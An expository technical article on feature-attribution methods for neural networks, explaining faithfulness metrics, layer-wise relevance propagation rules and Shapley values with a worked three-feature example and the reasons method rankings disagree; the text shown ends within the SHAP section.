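# Comparing layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP and RISE on faithfulness metrics, and why the rankings disagree

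## Attribution maps and what it means for one to be faithful

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input for how much it contributed to that output. The scored parts might be pixels or patches in a photograph that a neural network classifies as a horse, words in a film review that a model marks as positive, or columns of a table in a loan application. Dozens of methods compute such scores, including three well-known ones, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), SHAP and RISE. Researchers have long tried to establish which methods give scores that match what the model actually does. They have built metrics to test this, but a method that ranks near the top on one metric can rank near the bottom on another.

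A *feature* is the unit that receives a score. Whoever runs the method chooses whether that unit is a pixel, a square patch, a superpixel (a patch of similar pixels), a word piece, a table column or something else. An *attribution* is a list of scores, one per feature, for one output of a model on one input. The scores depend on the output chosen because a classifier has an output for each class, and the pixels that raise the "horse" output may lower the "car" output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the list as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a prediction among the features.

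People seldom read the list as numbers. Images usually get a heatmap in the shape of the input, with red where a feature pushed the output up and blue where it pushed it down (Ancona et al., 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). Text gets shaded words, and tables get bar charts. The colours are not standard. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) showed data scientists bar charts with blue for positive and red for negative.

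Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision. Such claims can be checked, but it is less clear exactly what to check. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the same attribution scores support several readings. A reader can take the scores as predictions of how far the output will move when each feature changes, only as an order of importance, or only as a way of picking out the top few features. Picking out the top few could mean either that the output depends on them or that they would be enough to produce it alone. Scores with the right order but the wrong sizes are correct as an order of importance but wrong as predictions of how far the output will move.

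### Two families of method

A neural network computes its output in layers of neurons, simple units that each combine numbers from the layer below. Propagation-based methods such as LRP run that computation forward and then work backwards. They start with the output, divide it among the neurons of the last layer, divide each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, and so on down to the input. This requires access to the network's weights and internal activations, but the number of passes through the network does not grow with the number of features. However, as Ancona and colleagues note, the scores are hard to relate to any change in the output, because these methods never alter the input to see how the output changes.

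Perturbation-based methods change the input, record how the output changes, and turn those changes into scores. In an early example from 2014, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey patch across a photograph and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. SHAP and RISE mostly work this way too, but they hide many features at once, in many different combinations. The scores rest on observed behaviour, and the method needs no access to the model's internals. But each altered input needs its own run of the model, and in 2017 Ancona and colleagues cited a method that could take hours for one image. The maps also depend on how much of the input is hidden at a time. On one photograph, Ancona and colleagues' maps concentrated on the main subject only when the grey patches were large.

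Most models need a complete input, so hiding a feature means putting something in its place. A classifier that expects 50,000 pixels cannot accept 49,000. The replacement value is called the *baseline*, and it might be black, grey or the average over a dataset. *Removal* means replacing a feature with the baseline or using a more elaborate method to hide it, such as blurring a region or having another model paint it in. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published methods all rely on removal. They sorted the methods by how each removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it summarises each feature's influence. In their catalogue, RISE sets hidden pixels to zero, while SHAP averages the output over replacement values drawn from data, so the two can record different outputs for the same hidden pixels.

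### Faithful, plausible, stable, accurate

An attribution is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what the model does with the input, whether or not people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for an accurate account of the reasoning process behind a prediction, while Shanklin and colleagues, writing six years later, ask for an accurate account of the model's behaviour on a particular input. The later definition is easier to work with because anyone who can run a model can observe its behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most work either leaves the idea informal or equates it with specific tests, and proposes two conditions instead. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for inputs changed in that way. The training condition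 is demanding, since many ordinary image classifiers were never trained on photographs with half their pixels blacked out.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an attribution is to a person, and an attribution can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, because a sensible-looking highlight hints that the answer is correct, but they contain nothing about how the model reached it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found a similar problem in methods already in use. An edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data, produced pictures strikingly similar to some methods' maps for an image classifier. Replacing the classifier's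 weights with random numbers, layer by layer, did not change the maps from a propagation-based method called Guided Backpropagation. Those maps looked plausible even though they depended on almost nothing the network had learned.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite case, a map that looked wrong but was right. The map came from an older type of horse classifier, built on image statistics called Fisher vectors. On some horse photographs, its LRP map was brightest in the lower left corner, where there was no horse. That corner contained a source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's support for "horse" weakened significantly. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's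 answer switched from car to horse. These tests are good evidence that the map was right about the corner, but they didn't check the rest of the map.

A model's accuracy is separate from the faithfulness of its attributions. The same classifier did very well on the benchmark's test images, and so did a neural network whose LRP map covered the horse and rider and whose answer barely changed when the tag was removed. Accuracy compares a model's outputs with the world, whereas faithfulness compares an attribution with the model. A wrong prediction can therefore have a perfectly faithful attribution, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human-made gold labels to test faithfulness. Models can also agree in their predictions and still have different attributions, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found using SHAP for every model.

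*Stability* is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) take the average distance Δ between the attribution for an input and the attributions for slightly altered versions of it, and compute the index 1/(1 + Δ), which equals 1 when the attributions are identical. A method that returned the same scores for every input would also get a 1, so the index does not measure faithfulness, and Sengupta and colleagues offer it as a complement. Stability can conflict with faithfulness, because if a model treats two nearly identical inputs very differently, faithful attributions for them have to differ too. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, formalise this conflict by defining faithfulness as closeness to the model's gradient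 (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) and robustness as similarity between the attributions of similar inputs. A method can satisfy both completely only for a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. Which property should take priority depends on the task, and the user studies they cite favoured faithful attributions for auditing a model and robust ones for what-if questions.

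Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows the right scores for a trained network. Human annotators cannot supply them, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A common proxy is to remove the features with high scores and see whether the output falls, or to remove those with low scores and see whether it stays about the same. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this practice to the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, which they do not endorse.

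### Two disagreements

Two methods can give different maps for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on one prediction and 21 had run into conflicts between them. The researchers then compared six methods: LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input), KernelSHAP (a form of SHAP) and four methods based on gradients. They did not include LRP or RISE. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods scored under 0.1 on rank agreement, the share of the top 11 words that two attributions put in the same position. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, 14 of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring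 superpixels, while two of the gradient methods had a rank correlation of 0.001 when scoring single pixels.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces some conflicts between methods to how they remove, or mask, features and how they handle interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A single method can also give conflicting maps when its baseline or another setting changes, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out in a study of flood detection from radar images. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they met such conflicts in their daily work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, and another five described no explicit way of resolving the conflicts.

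Faithfulness metrics can identify the better attribution map only if they agree. Verdicts on LRP, SHAP and RISE are hard to reconcile because two metrics can rank the same methods differently. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, compared five methods for text by how often a metric favoured a method's scores over random ones. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, ranked first (0.561) on a metric that partly masks each word in proportion to its score, but fourth (0.372) on one that completely deletes the top-scoring words. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports that metrics which alter pixels step by step tend to rank methods similarly, while metrics designed to fix the weaknesses of this step-by-step approach give notably different rankings.

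Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, the metrics rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. They show that this holds for every pair among three existing metrics, but not how often such reversals happen in practice. They argue that the metrics all measure accuracy about the model's behaviour, but are based on different interpretations of what an attribution means. More careful measurement would not remove that difference. There are also measurement problems, mainly because removing parts of an input can produce inputs unlike any the model was trained on. A benchmark result can reflect both these problems and the difference in interpretation.

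### A function with three features

A small function shows the reversal with no measurement trouble at all:

f(x) = 3·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 2·x3

Take the input (1, 1, 1), where f is 5, and the baseline (0, 0, 0), where f is 0. The max term is what a single ReLU neuron computes, a standard unit in neural networks that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Three features give eight subsets to keep:

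| Features kept | Input to the model | f |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| x2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| x3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| x1, x2 | (1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| x1, x3 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| x2, x3 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| all | (1, 1, 1) | 5 |

x3 adds 2 wherever it appears, whatever else is present. x1 and x2 add nothing singly and 3 together. Which feature is the most important? Start from the full input and remove one feature, and the output falls by 3 for x1, by 3 for x2 and by 2 for x3, so x1 and x2 tie for first place. Start from the baseline and add one feature, and the output rises by 0, 0 and 2. Now x3 is first and the others look useless. The totals do not fit the output either: the falls add up to 8 and the rises to 2, for an output of 5.

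Suppose one attribution ranks x1 first and another ranks x3 first. If the metric removes the top feature and counts a larger fall in output as better, the attribution that ranks x1 first wins, with a fall of 3 against 2. If the metric keeps only the top feature and counts a higher output as better, the one that ranks x3 first wins, with an output of 2 against 0. Both results follow from the table, and the ranking reverses even though we know the formula exactly. So access to every weight in a network does not by itself determine which attribution is correct.

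A natural description of f at this input is that x1 and x2 contribute 3 as a pair and x3 contributes 2. That description is hard to improve on, but an attribution has only one number per feature, so every method needs a rule for whether to split the 3 between x1 and x2, count it in full for each, or leave it out.

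## Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP allocates the shared 3 by working backwards through the network's own arithmetic, but the choice of rule at each step is left open. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defined the method by a set of constraints. Many formulas satisfy them, so LRP is a family of methods.

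Neuron i has an activation a_i, the number it passes on, and its connection to neuron j has a weight w_ij. In the forward pass, i contributes z_ij = a_i·w_ij to j. The total for j, z_j, is the sum of these contributions from all its input neurons plus a constant b_j, called the *bias*. An activation function such as ReLU then turns z_j into a_j.

In the backward pass each neuron gets a score, its *relevance*. The relevance of the output neuron is the output itself. Neuron j then sends a share s_ij of its relevance R_j to each neuron i that fed it, and i adds up what it receives:

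R_i = Σ_j s_ij·R_j

If the shares that j sends out add up to 1, every layer has the same total relevance and the scores of the input features sum to the output. This is the *conservation* property. An LRP rule is a formula for s_ij.

Conservation alone does not guarantee sensible scores. The linear function 3·x1 − x2 has an output of 2 at the input (1, 1). The scores (3, −1) sum to 2, but so do (1.5, 0.5), which divide the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The second pair gives x2 a positive score even though x2 lowers the output. Bach and colleagues use a similar case to argue that the signs of the scores must also make sense. Relevance also differs from sensitivity. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out that, in a linear model, sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by its weight alone, whereas a decomposition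 also takes into account whether the pixel is active.

### The rules on one example

The function f from the previous section is a small network. One hidden neuron takes x1 and x2 with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1, and a second hidden neuron passes x3 on unchanged. The output neuron adds their activations with weights 3 and 2. At (1, 1, 1) both hidden neurons have an activation of 1, so LRP assigns 3 of the output of 5 to the first and 2 to the second. The LRP rules differ in how they pass the 3 on to x1 and x2.

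The *0-rule* makes each share proportional to the contribution, s_ij = z_ij/z_j. The first hidden neuron gets contributions of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1, for a total of 1, so x1 and x2 each receive 1/1 of its relevance of 3. The scores are (3, 3, 2), which sum to 8 instead of 5 because the bias receives the other −3. Bach and colleagues give R_j·(1 − b_j/z_j) as the general formula for the relevance a neuron passes to its inputs, which here is 3 × 2 = 6. They also allow spreading the bias's share over the inputs. Spreading the −3 evenly would turn the scores into (1.5, 1.5, 2).

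When z_j is close to zero, the 0-rule's shares become enormous. The *epsilon rule* adds a small constant ε to the denominator's magnitude, which reduces the scores passed through weakly activated neurons. A very large ε would absorb all the relevance.

The *alpha-beta rule* divides positive and negative contributions separately:

s_ij = α·z⁺_ij/z⁺_j − β·z⁻_ij/z⁻_j, with α − β = 1

Here z⁺ keeps only the positive contributions (and a positive bias) and z⁻ only the negative ones. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, which is the same rule with the sign of β flipped. A common setting is α = 2, β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺-rule, which ignores negative contributions. Since activations after a ReLU are never negative, the z⁺-rule propagates relevance only along positive weights. On the running example it ignores the negative bias, splits the 3 evenly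 and gives (1.5, 1.5, 2).

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of the *gamma rule* that adds γ times the positive part of each weight to that weight before computing the shares. With γ = 0, the rule treats positive and negative contributions equally, and as γ grows, it approaches the positive-weights rule. In the running example, if the bias counts as one more input, x1 and x2 each score 3·(1 + γ)/(1 + 2γ), while x3 stays at 2.

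| Rule | Share of R_j sent to neuron i | Scores for x1, x2, x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | z_ij / z_j | 3, 3, 2 | 8 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.25 in the hidden layer | z_ij / (z_j + ε) for positive z_j | 2.4, 2.4, 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | as the 0-rule, with w_ij + γ·w⁺_ij as weights | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| Positive weights only | z⁺_ij / z⁺_j | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 5 |

x1 and x2 rank first when γ is below 1, and x3 ranks first when it is above 1. Changing the rule therefore reverses the order even though the network, input and output stay the same. The 0-rule's scores happen to equal the drops in output when each feature is removed alone, so it does better on a metric that removes the top feature, while the positive-weights rule does better on one that keeps only the top feature.

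Ignoring negative contributions can hide how strongly inputs oppose each other, which the running example doesn't show. *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) compares two tiny networks with two inputs of 1 each. In the first network, the hidden neurons compute 2 − 1 and −1 + 2. In the second, they compute 2 − 1 and −5 + 6. All four neurons have an activation of 1, and the positive-weights rule scores the inputs equally in both networks, even though the opposing contributions are much larger in the second. The 0-rule would give the second network's inputs scores of −3 and 5. The paper proposes a rule that accounts for the absolute magnitudes of the contributions.

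### The 0-rule is gradient times input

In a network made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values), the 0-rule gives each feature a relevance score equal to its value times the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) credits this result to several earlier papers, including one by Ancona and colleagues.

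The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose every neuron j in some layer has relevance a_j·g_j, where g_j is the derivative of the output with respect to a_j. This holds at the output, where the derivative is 1. An active ReLU neuron has a_j = z_j, so the 0-rule sends neuron i the amount (a_i·w_ij/z_j)·z_j·g_j, which simplifies to a_i·w_ij·g_j. Summing over the active neurons gives a_i times Σ_j w_ij·g_j, and by the chain rule that sum is g_i. Inactive neurons pass on neither relevance nor a derivative. The same form therefore holds one layer down, and so on to the input. In the running example, the gradient is (3, 3, 2) and every input is 1, so the scores are also (3, 3, 2).

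This makes LRP easy to program, because software that computes gradients can compute LRP scores in one backward pass if it replaces some of the local derivatives. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), for example, writes the epsilon rule as the input times a modified gradient. But the 0-rule also inherits the faults of the gradient, which can vary sharply between neighboring pixels in deep networks. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found this noise pronounced in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, but not visible in large language models. They therefore used the epsilon rule for language models and the gamma rule for the linear layers of vision transformers.

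People mix rules within one network because of the same trade-off. Rules that favour positive contributions give cleaner maps, while the 0-rule and epsilon rule retain negative evidence, which helps tell one class from another. A common mixture for image classifiers uses the 0-rule or epsilon rule in the final dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below.

### Where Deep Taylor decomposition justifies a rule

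The rules so far rest on intuition, but Montavon and colleagues' Deep Taylor decomposition (2017) derives some of them. It replaces a neuron's function with a linear approximation around a *reference point*, and gives each input a share equal to its slope times its difference from its value at that point. If the neuron's output at the reference point is zero and the approximation is exact, the shares add up to the neuron's output.

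In the running example, the function to decompose is 3·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which reaches zero on the line x1 + x2 = 1. If the reference point is (0.5, 0.5), x1 and x2 each differ from it by 0.5, and the slope is 3, so each gets 1.5, as under the positive-weights rule. If the reference point is (0, 1), also on that line, they get 3 and 0. Approximating around the input itself gives 3 and 3 with −3 left over, which is the 0-rule's result. The framework therefore justifies a rule only if the choice of reference point is itself justified.

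Sixt and colleagues list the rules it yields. The positive-weights rule applies to layers whose inputs cannot be negative, such as those that follow a ReLU. Separate rules cover inputs that can take any value and inputs within fixed bounds, such as pixels. All three rules produce non-negative scores when the incoming relevance is non-negative. The popular setting α = 2, β = 1 can produce negative scores, so it needs some other justification.

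### Batch normalisation and canonisation

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers. After training, such a layer subtracts a fixed mean from each value, divides by a fixed standard deviation, multiplies by a weight and adds a bias. Although these steps are linear, they can affect LRP scores, because most LRP rules give different scores when the same calculation is spread over two layers instead of one.

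Suppose a linear layer computes y = −x1 − x2 and a normalisation layer then computes −y − 1, which gives x1 + x2 − 1, as in the running example. At (1, 1), y is −2 and contributes +2 to the second step, so the positive-weights rule assigns all 3 units of relevance to y. But x1 and x2 each contribute −1 to y, and the rule passes relevance only to positive contributions, so both features get 0 instead of 1.5. Methods that always give the same scores to networks computing the same function are *implementation invariant*, and LRP in general is not. The 0-rule avoids this problem in ReLU networks because it equals gradient times input, and the gradient doesn't depend on how the function is written.

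*Canonisation* rewrites the network before applying LRP. For a linear layer with weights w_L and bias b_L, followed by batch normalisation with weight w_BN, bias b_BN and variance σ, Pahde and colleagues merge the two into one layer with

w_new = w_BN·w_L/√(σ + ε) and b_new = w_BN·(b_L − μ)/√(σ + ε) + b_BN

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example above, the merge restores the original weights of 1 and bias of −1. The network DenseNet is harder, because it places a ReLU between the normalisation and the next linear layer. Pahde and colleagues first swap the two, using a ReLU with a shifted threshold, and then merge.

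Canonisation was tested on ImageNet photographs by blurring the highest-scoring regions and measuring the drop in output. On DenseNet-121, it raised the faithfulness score of the positive-weights rule from 0.15 to 0.31 and that of a mixture of epsilon and positive-weights rules from 0.26 to 0.33. On ResNet-18 it made no difference. On EfficientNet-B0 it lowered the score of a setting based on α = 2, β = 1 from 0.29 to 0.20. Canonisation therefore does not reliably improve faithfulness scores, even though it removes an arbitrary choice.

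### Attention, softmax and layer normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, raise harder problems. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token (a word piece or image patch). It compares queries with keys to get a table of scores, uses softmax to turn each row into positive weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted averages of the values. In matrix form, the weights are A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and the outputs are O = AV, where d is the length of a key.

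The simple rules assume that a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with fixed weights. Attention multiplies the attention weights A by the values V, and both depend on the input, so there is no obvious way to divide the relevance between them. Softmax is strongly non-linear, and it gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when every score is zero, as if it had a hidden bias. *Layer normalisation* rescales each token's values by their own standard deviation, and approximating it around the actual input sends over 99% of the relevance to the leftover bias term instead of the inputs at typical settings.

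Ali and colleagues had dealt with this in 2022 by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants, a method now called CP-LRP. Relevance then flows only through the values, and the queries and keys get none. Achtibat and colleagues derive separate rules for each operation:

- For a product of two quantities, each gets half of the relevance. For the attention output, this means that the weight A_ji and the value V_ip each receive A_ji·V_ip/(2·O_jp + ε) of the relevance of O_jp, summed over the outputs they feed.
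- For softmax, with score x_i, output s_i and incoming relevance R_i, score i gets x_i·(R_i − s_i·Σ_j R_j). The hidden bias absorbs the rest.
- For layer normalisation, each value keeps the relevance that arrives at it. This is the same as treating the normalising factor as a constant, and Achtibat and colleagues derive it by putting the reference point at zero.

Elementwise activation functions also pass relevance on unchanged. The softmax rule uses the input itself as its reference point, while the normalisation rule uses zero. Each choice has a reason, but no single principle determines both.

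*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the halving rule's scores depend on the order of multiplication. If 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, the rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4), the rule assigns 12 to the 2. Yet setting any one of the three numbers to zero lowers the output by the full 24. The team also trained a small attention network without softmax on handwritten digits and evaluated it in both orders. The outputs were identical, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. Real transformers have a softmax between the two products, which prevents the same direct test.

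They then compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT, an older language model, using sentences from film reviews. CP-LRP's scores correlated better with the change in output when a single token is masked, at 0.52 against 0.22. AttnLRP scored higher on a test that removes tokens one after another, at 0.83 against 0.79. With full-length IMDB reviews, the correlations were almost equal (0.26 and 0.25) and CP-LRP led on the removal test. You and colleagues blame AttnLRP's softmax rule for its weaker results, since skipping the rule helped most in the middle and later layers. When the scores going into softmax are large but similar, the attention looks flat, and the local slope doesn't capture how much the output would change if a token were removed. Their evidence comes from a single model, so the explanation may not carry over to larger ones.

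### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work fills gaps in earlier versions of LRP for transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the multilayer perceptrons, the dense layers between them. Older results for "LRP on transformers" may therefore describe an incomplete method. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions also left out relevance for the tokens' positions.

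*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which propagates relevance through the graph of elementary operations that software records to compute gradients, rather than layer by layer. Each operation distributes its relevance once it has received relevance from every operation that used its output. If a step needs information from further down the graph, the program stores the step as a "promise" and completes it later. This should spare researchers from writing new code for every architecture. It may not solve the grouping problem, though, because the graph still records one order of multiplication.

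*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) makes the most thorough change, which is to what LRP explains. It addresses VMamba, an image classifier that replaces attention with a running state carried along a sequence of patches. Like DeepLIFT, the method divides up the difference between the outputs for the actual input and a reference input, rather than the output itself. Biases are the same for both inputs, so they cancel. In the running example with reference (0, 0, 0), the first hidden neuron's total rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while its activation rises by 1, from 0 to 1. The neuron therefore passes on half of each input's effect, and the scores are (1.5, 1.5, 2), which sum to 5.

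On VMamba, the scores from MambaLRP, an earlier LRP method for such models, missed the output they should sum to by a median of 31% on the smaller model and 19% on the larger one, while MambaLIFT's error was negligible. MambaLIFT also treats the three factors in a product symmetrically. With a reference of zero, each factor in 2 × 3 × 4 would receive 8. Kakati and Puhan do not take exact conservation as proof of faithfulness, or even of correct code. When they deliberately introduced an error into one derivative, the scores still summed correctly, and only a separate test caught the error.

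### Choosing rules by a faithfulness test

Because LRP offers many rules, users have to choose one for each type of layer. Pahde and colleagues note that people often neglect this step, and propose using metrics to make the choice. They divided the layers of an image classifier, VGG-13, into four groups and tried six values of γ for each group, with and without canonisation, for a total of 2,592 settings. They measured faithfulness, how well the map locates the object and how concise it is, and the best setting was different for each metric. Large γ in the lowest layers worked best on all three, but the best values for the other layers differed.

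The choice of propagation rule can decide a comparison. Achtibat and colleagues scored methods on a vision transformer by the gap between removing the least relevant patches first and removing the most relevant first. CP-LRP with the epsilon rule scored 2.53, well below KernelSHAP at 4.71. Changing only the rule, to gamma, raised its score to 6.06, ahead of KernelSHAP. AttnLRP, also with the gamma rule, scored 6.19. So most of LRP's advantage over KernelSHAP in this test came from using gamma instead of epsilon, and very little came from AttnLRP's new rules for attention. They also say that adjusting γ remains crucial for vision transformers.

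If researchers choose LRP's rule with a removal test and then use the same test to compare LRP with SHAP or RISE, they are comparing a tuned method with methods that may not have been tuned for that test. A good result would show that some version of LRP can do well on the test, but not that LRP is more faithful in general, since another metric would have led them to another rule. Tuning on one set of images and testing on another only partly helps. Kakati and Puhan did this with two separate sets of 1,000 images, and MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP on the held-out set when the test replaced pixels with the mean colour. When the test used blurred pixels instead, the two methods were equivalent on the larger model, and on the smaller one the result established only that MambaLIFT was not meaningfully worse.

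### Maps that barely depend on the class

Sixt and colleagues found that some LRP rules produce nearly the same map for different classes on the same photograph, although the maps should differ. With the positive-weights rule on the classifier VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Across 200 ImageNet photographs, the similarity between the maps for the correct class and a random class was very close to 1 for this rule and several related methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

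They also repeated Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomisation test, working from the top layer down. The maps from the positive-weights rule stayed nearly the same even after some convolutional layers had been randomised. (They found a bug in the original test too. It had made Guided Backpropagation's maps look unchanged for the early layers as well, although the method still failed when the later layers were randomised.)

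Under the positive-weights rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares, and multiplying many such matrices tends to remove differences between starting relevances. Suppose two neurons in every layer each send 60% of their relevance straight down and 40% across. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer they have (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), after two (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and after three (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an infinite product of such matrices converges to a *rank-1 matrix*, which maps every starting relevance to the same pattern, differing only in scale. Real networks are finite, but in a six-layer network, random starting relevances were almost perfectly aligned by the time they reached the input.

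Negative shares can prevent this convergence. The 0-rule does not converge because it follows the gradient, and DeepLIFT does not because it mixes positive and negative relevance on the way down. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Alpha-beta rules with α = 2, β = 1 still converged in their tests, despite their negative shares. Using the 0-rule in the dense layers and alpha-beta below them helped on VGG-16, but mainly by making coarse regions of the map brighter or darker without changing the detail within them. This combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

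LRP's developers have disputed how much weight the randomisation test deserves, notably Binder and colleagues in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). A method that returned fresh random noise would pass the test easily. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact, and features that strongly activate those layers may still influence the randomised output, so even a faithful map might keep some of its shape. Pahde and colleagues, who cite Binder and colleagues on this point, saw a related effect when they compared maps for different classes. Canonisation often made these maps more similar, which counts against a method, and they attributed this to the maps focusing more tightly on the object.

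These points weaken the case for ranking methods by how much their maps change. They do much less to defend the positive-weights rule, because the convergence proof does not involve randomised weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably, as showing the input information that the network uses in its decision rather than scoring the inputs. That information may be useful, but it is not an attribution in the sense of a list of scores for one output.

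A removal test may not detect that a method produces nearly the same map for every class. In Pahde and colleagues' results for VGG-16 without canonisation, Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to the positive-weights rule, had a similarity of 1.00 between maps for different classes, against 0.57 for the mixture of epsilon and positive-weights rules. Yet the two methods had similar faithfulness scores, 0.35 and 0.36 respectively. Sixt and colleagues point out that the usual benchmark photographs contain objects of only one class, and on such a photograph a map that highlights the object will score well whichever class it is supposed to explain.

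## Shapley-value estimates

LRP's scores depend on the choice of rule and sometimes on how the network is written. The Shapley value avoids both problems because it uses only the model's outputs for different subsets of the features. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to individual predictions in 2010, with features as the members and the model's output as the earnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave the approach its usual name, SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

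### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the output when only the features in subset S are kept. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every subset that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all n! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the formula has a simple reading. The features arrive one at a time in random order, each gets the change in output that its arrival causes, and φ_i is the average of what i gets.

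In the running example, x3 adds 2 in every order, so it scores 2. x1 adds 3 if x2 comes before it and nothing otherwise. x2 comes before x1 in half of the six orders, so x1 scores 1.5. The formula gives the same score, because x1 adds 3 to the subsets {x2} and {x2, x3}, which have weights of 1/6 and 1/3, and adds nothing to the other two. By symmetry, x2 also scores 1.5. The scores (1.5, 1.5, 2) sum to the output of 5.

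Shapley's case for the formula was that no other one satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

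Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof. If the empty set has value 0, any value function is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which equals 1 when all the members of some set T are present and 0 otherwise. In a simple game, the dummy axiom gives 0 to everything outside T, and symmetry and efficiency give each member of T 1/|T|. Additivity then determines the scores for the weighted sum. The running example is 3 times the simple game for {x1, x2} plus 2 times the one for {x3}, so the axioms require the 3 to be split evenly, with 1.5 each for x1 and x2.

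Lundberg and Lee list different properties and argue that symmetry is redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that it is not. Attributions computed from one fixed order of arrival also satisfy the listed properties. In the running example, the order x1, x2, x3 would give (0, 3, 2).

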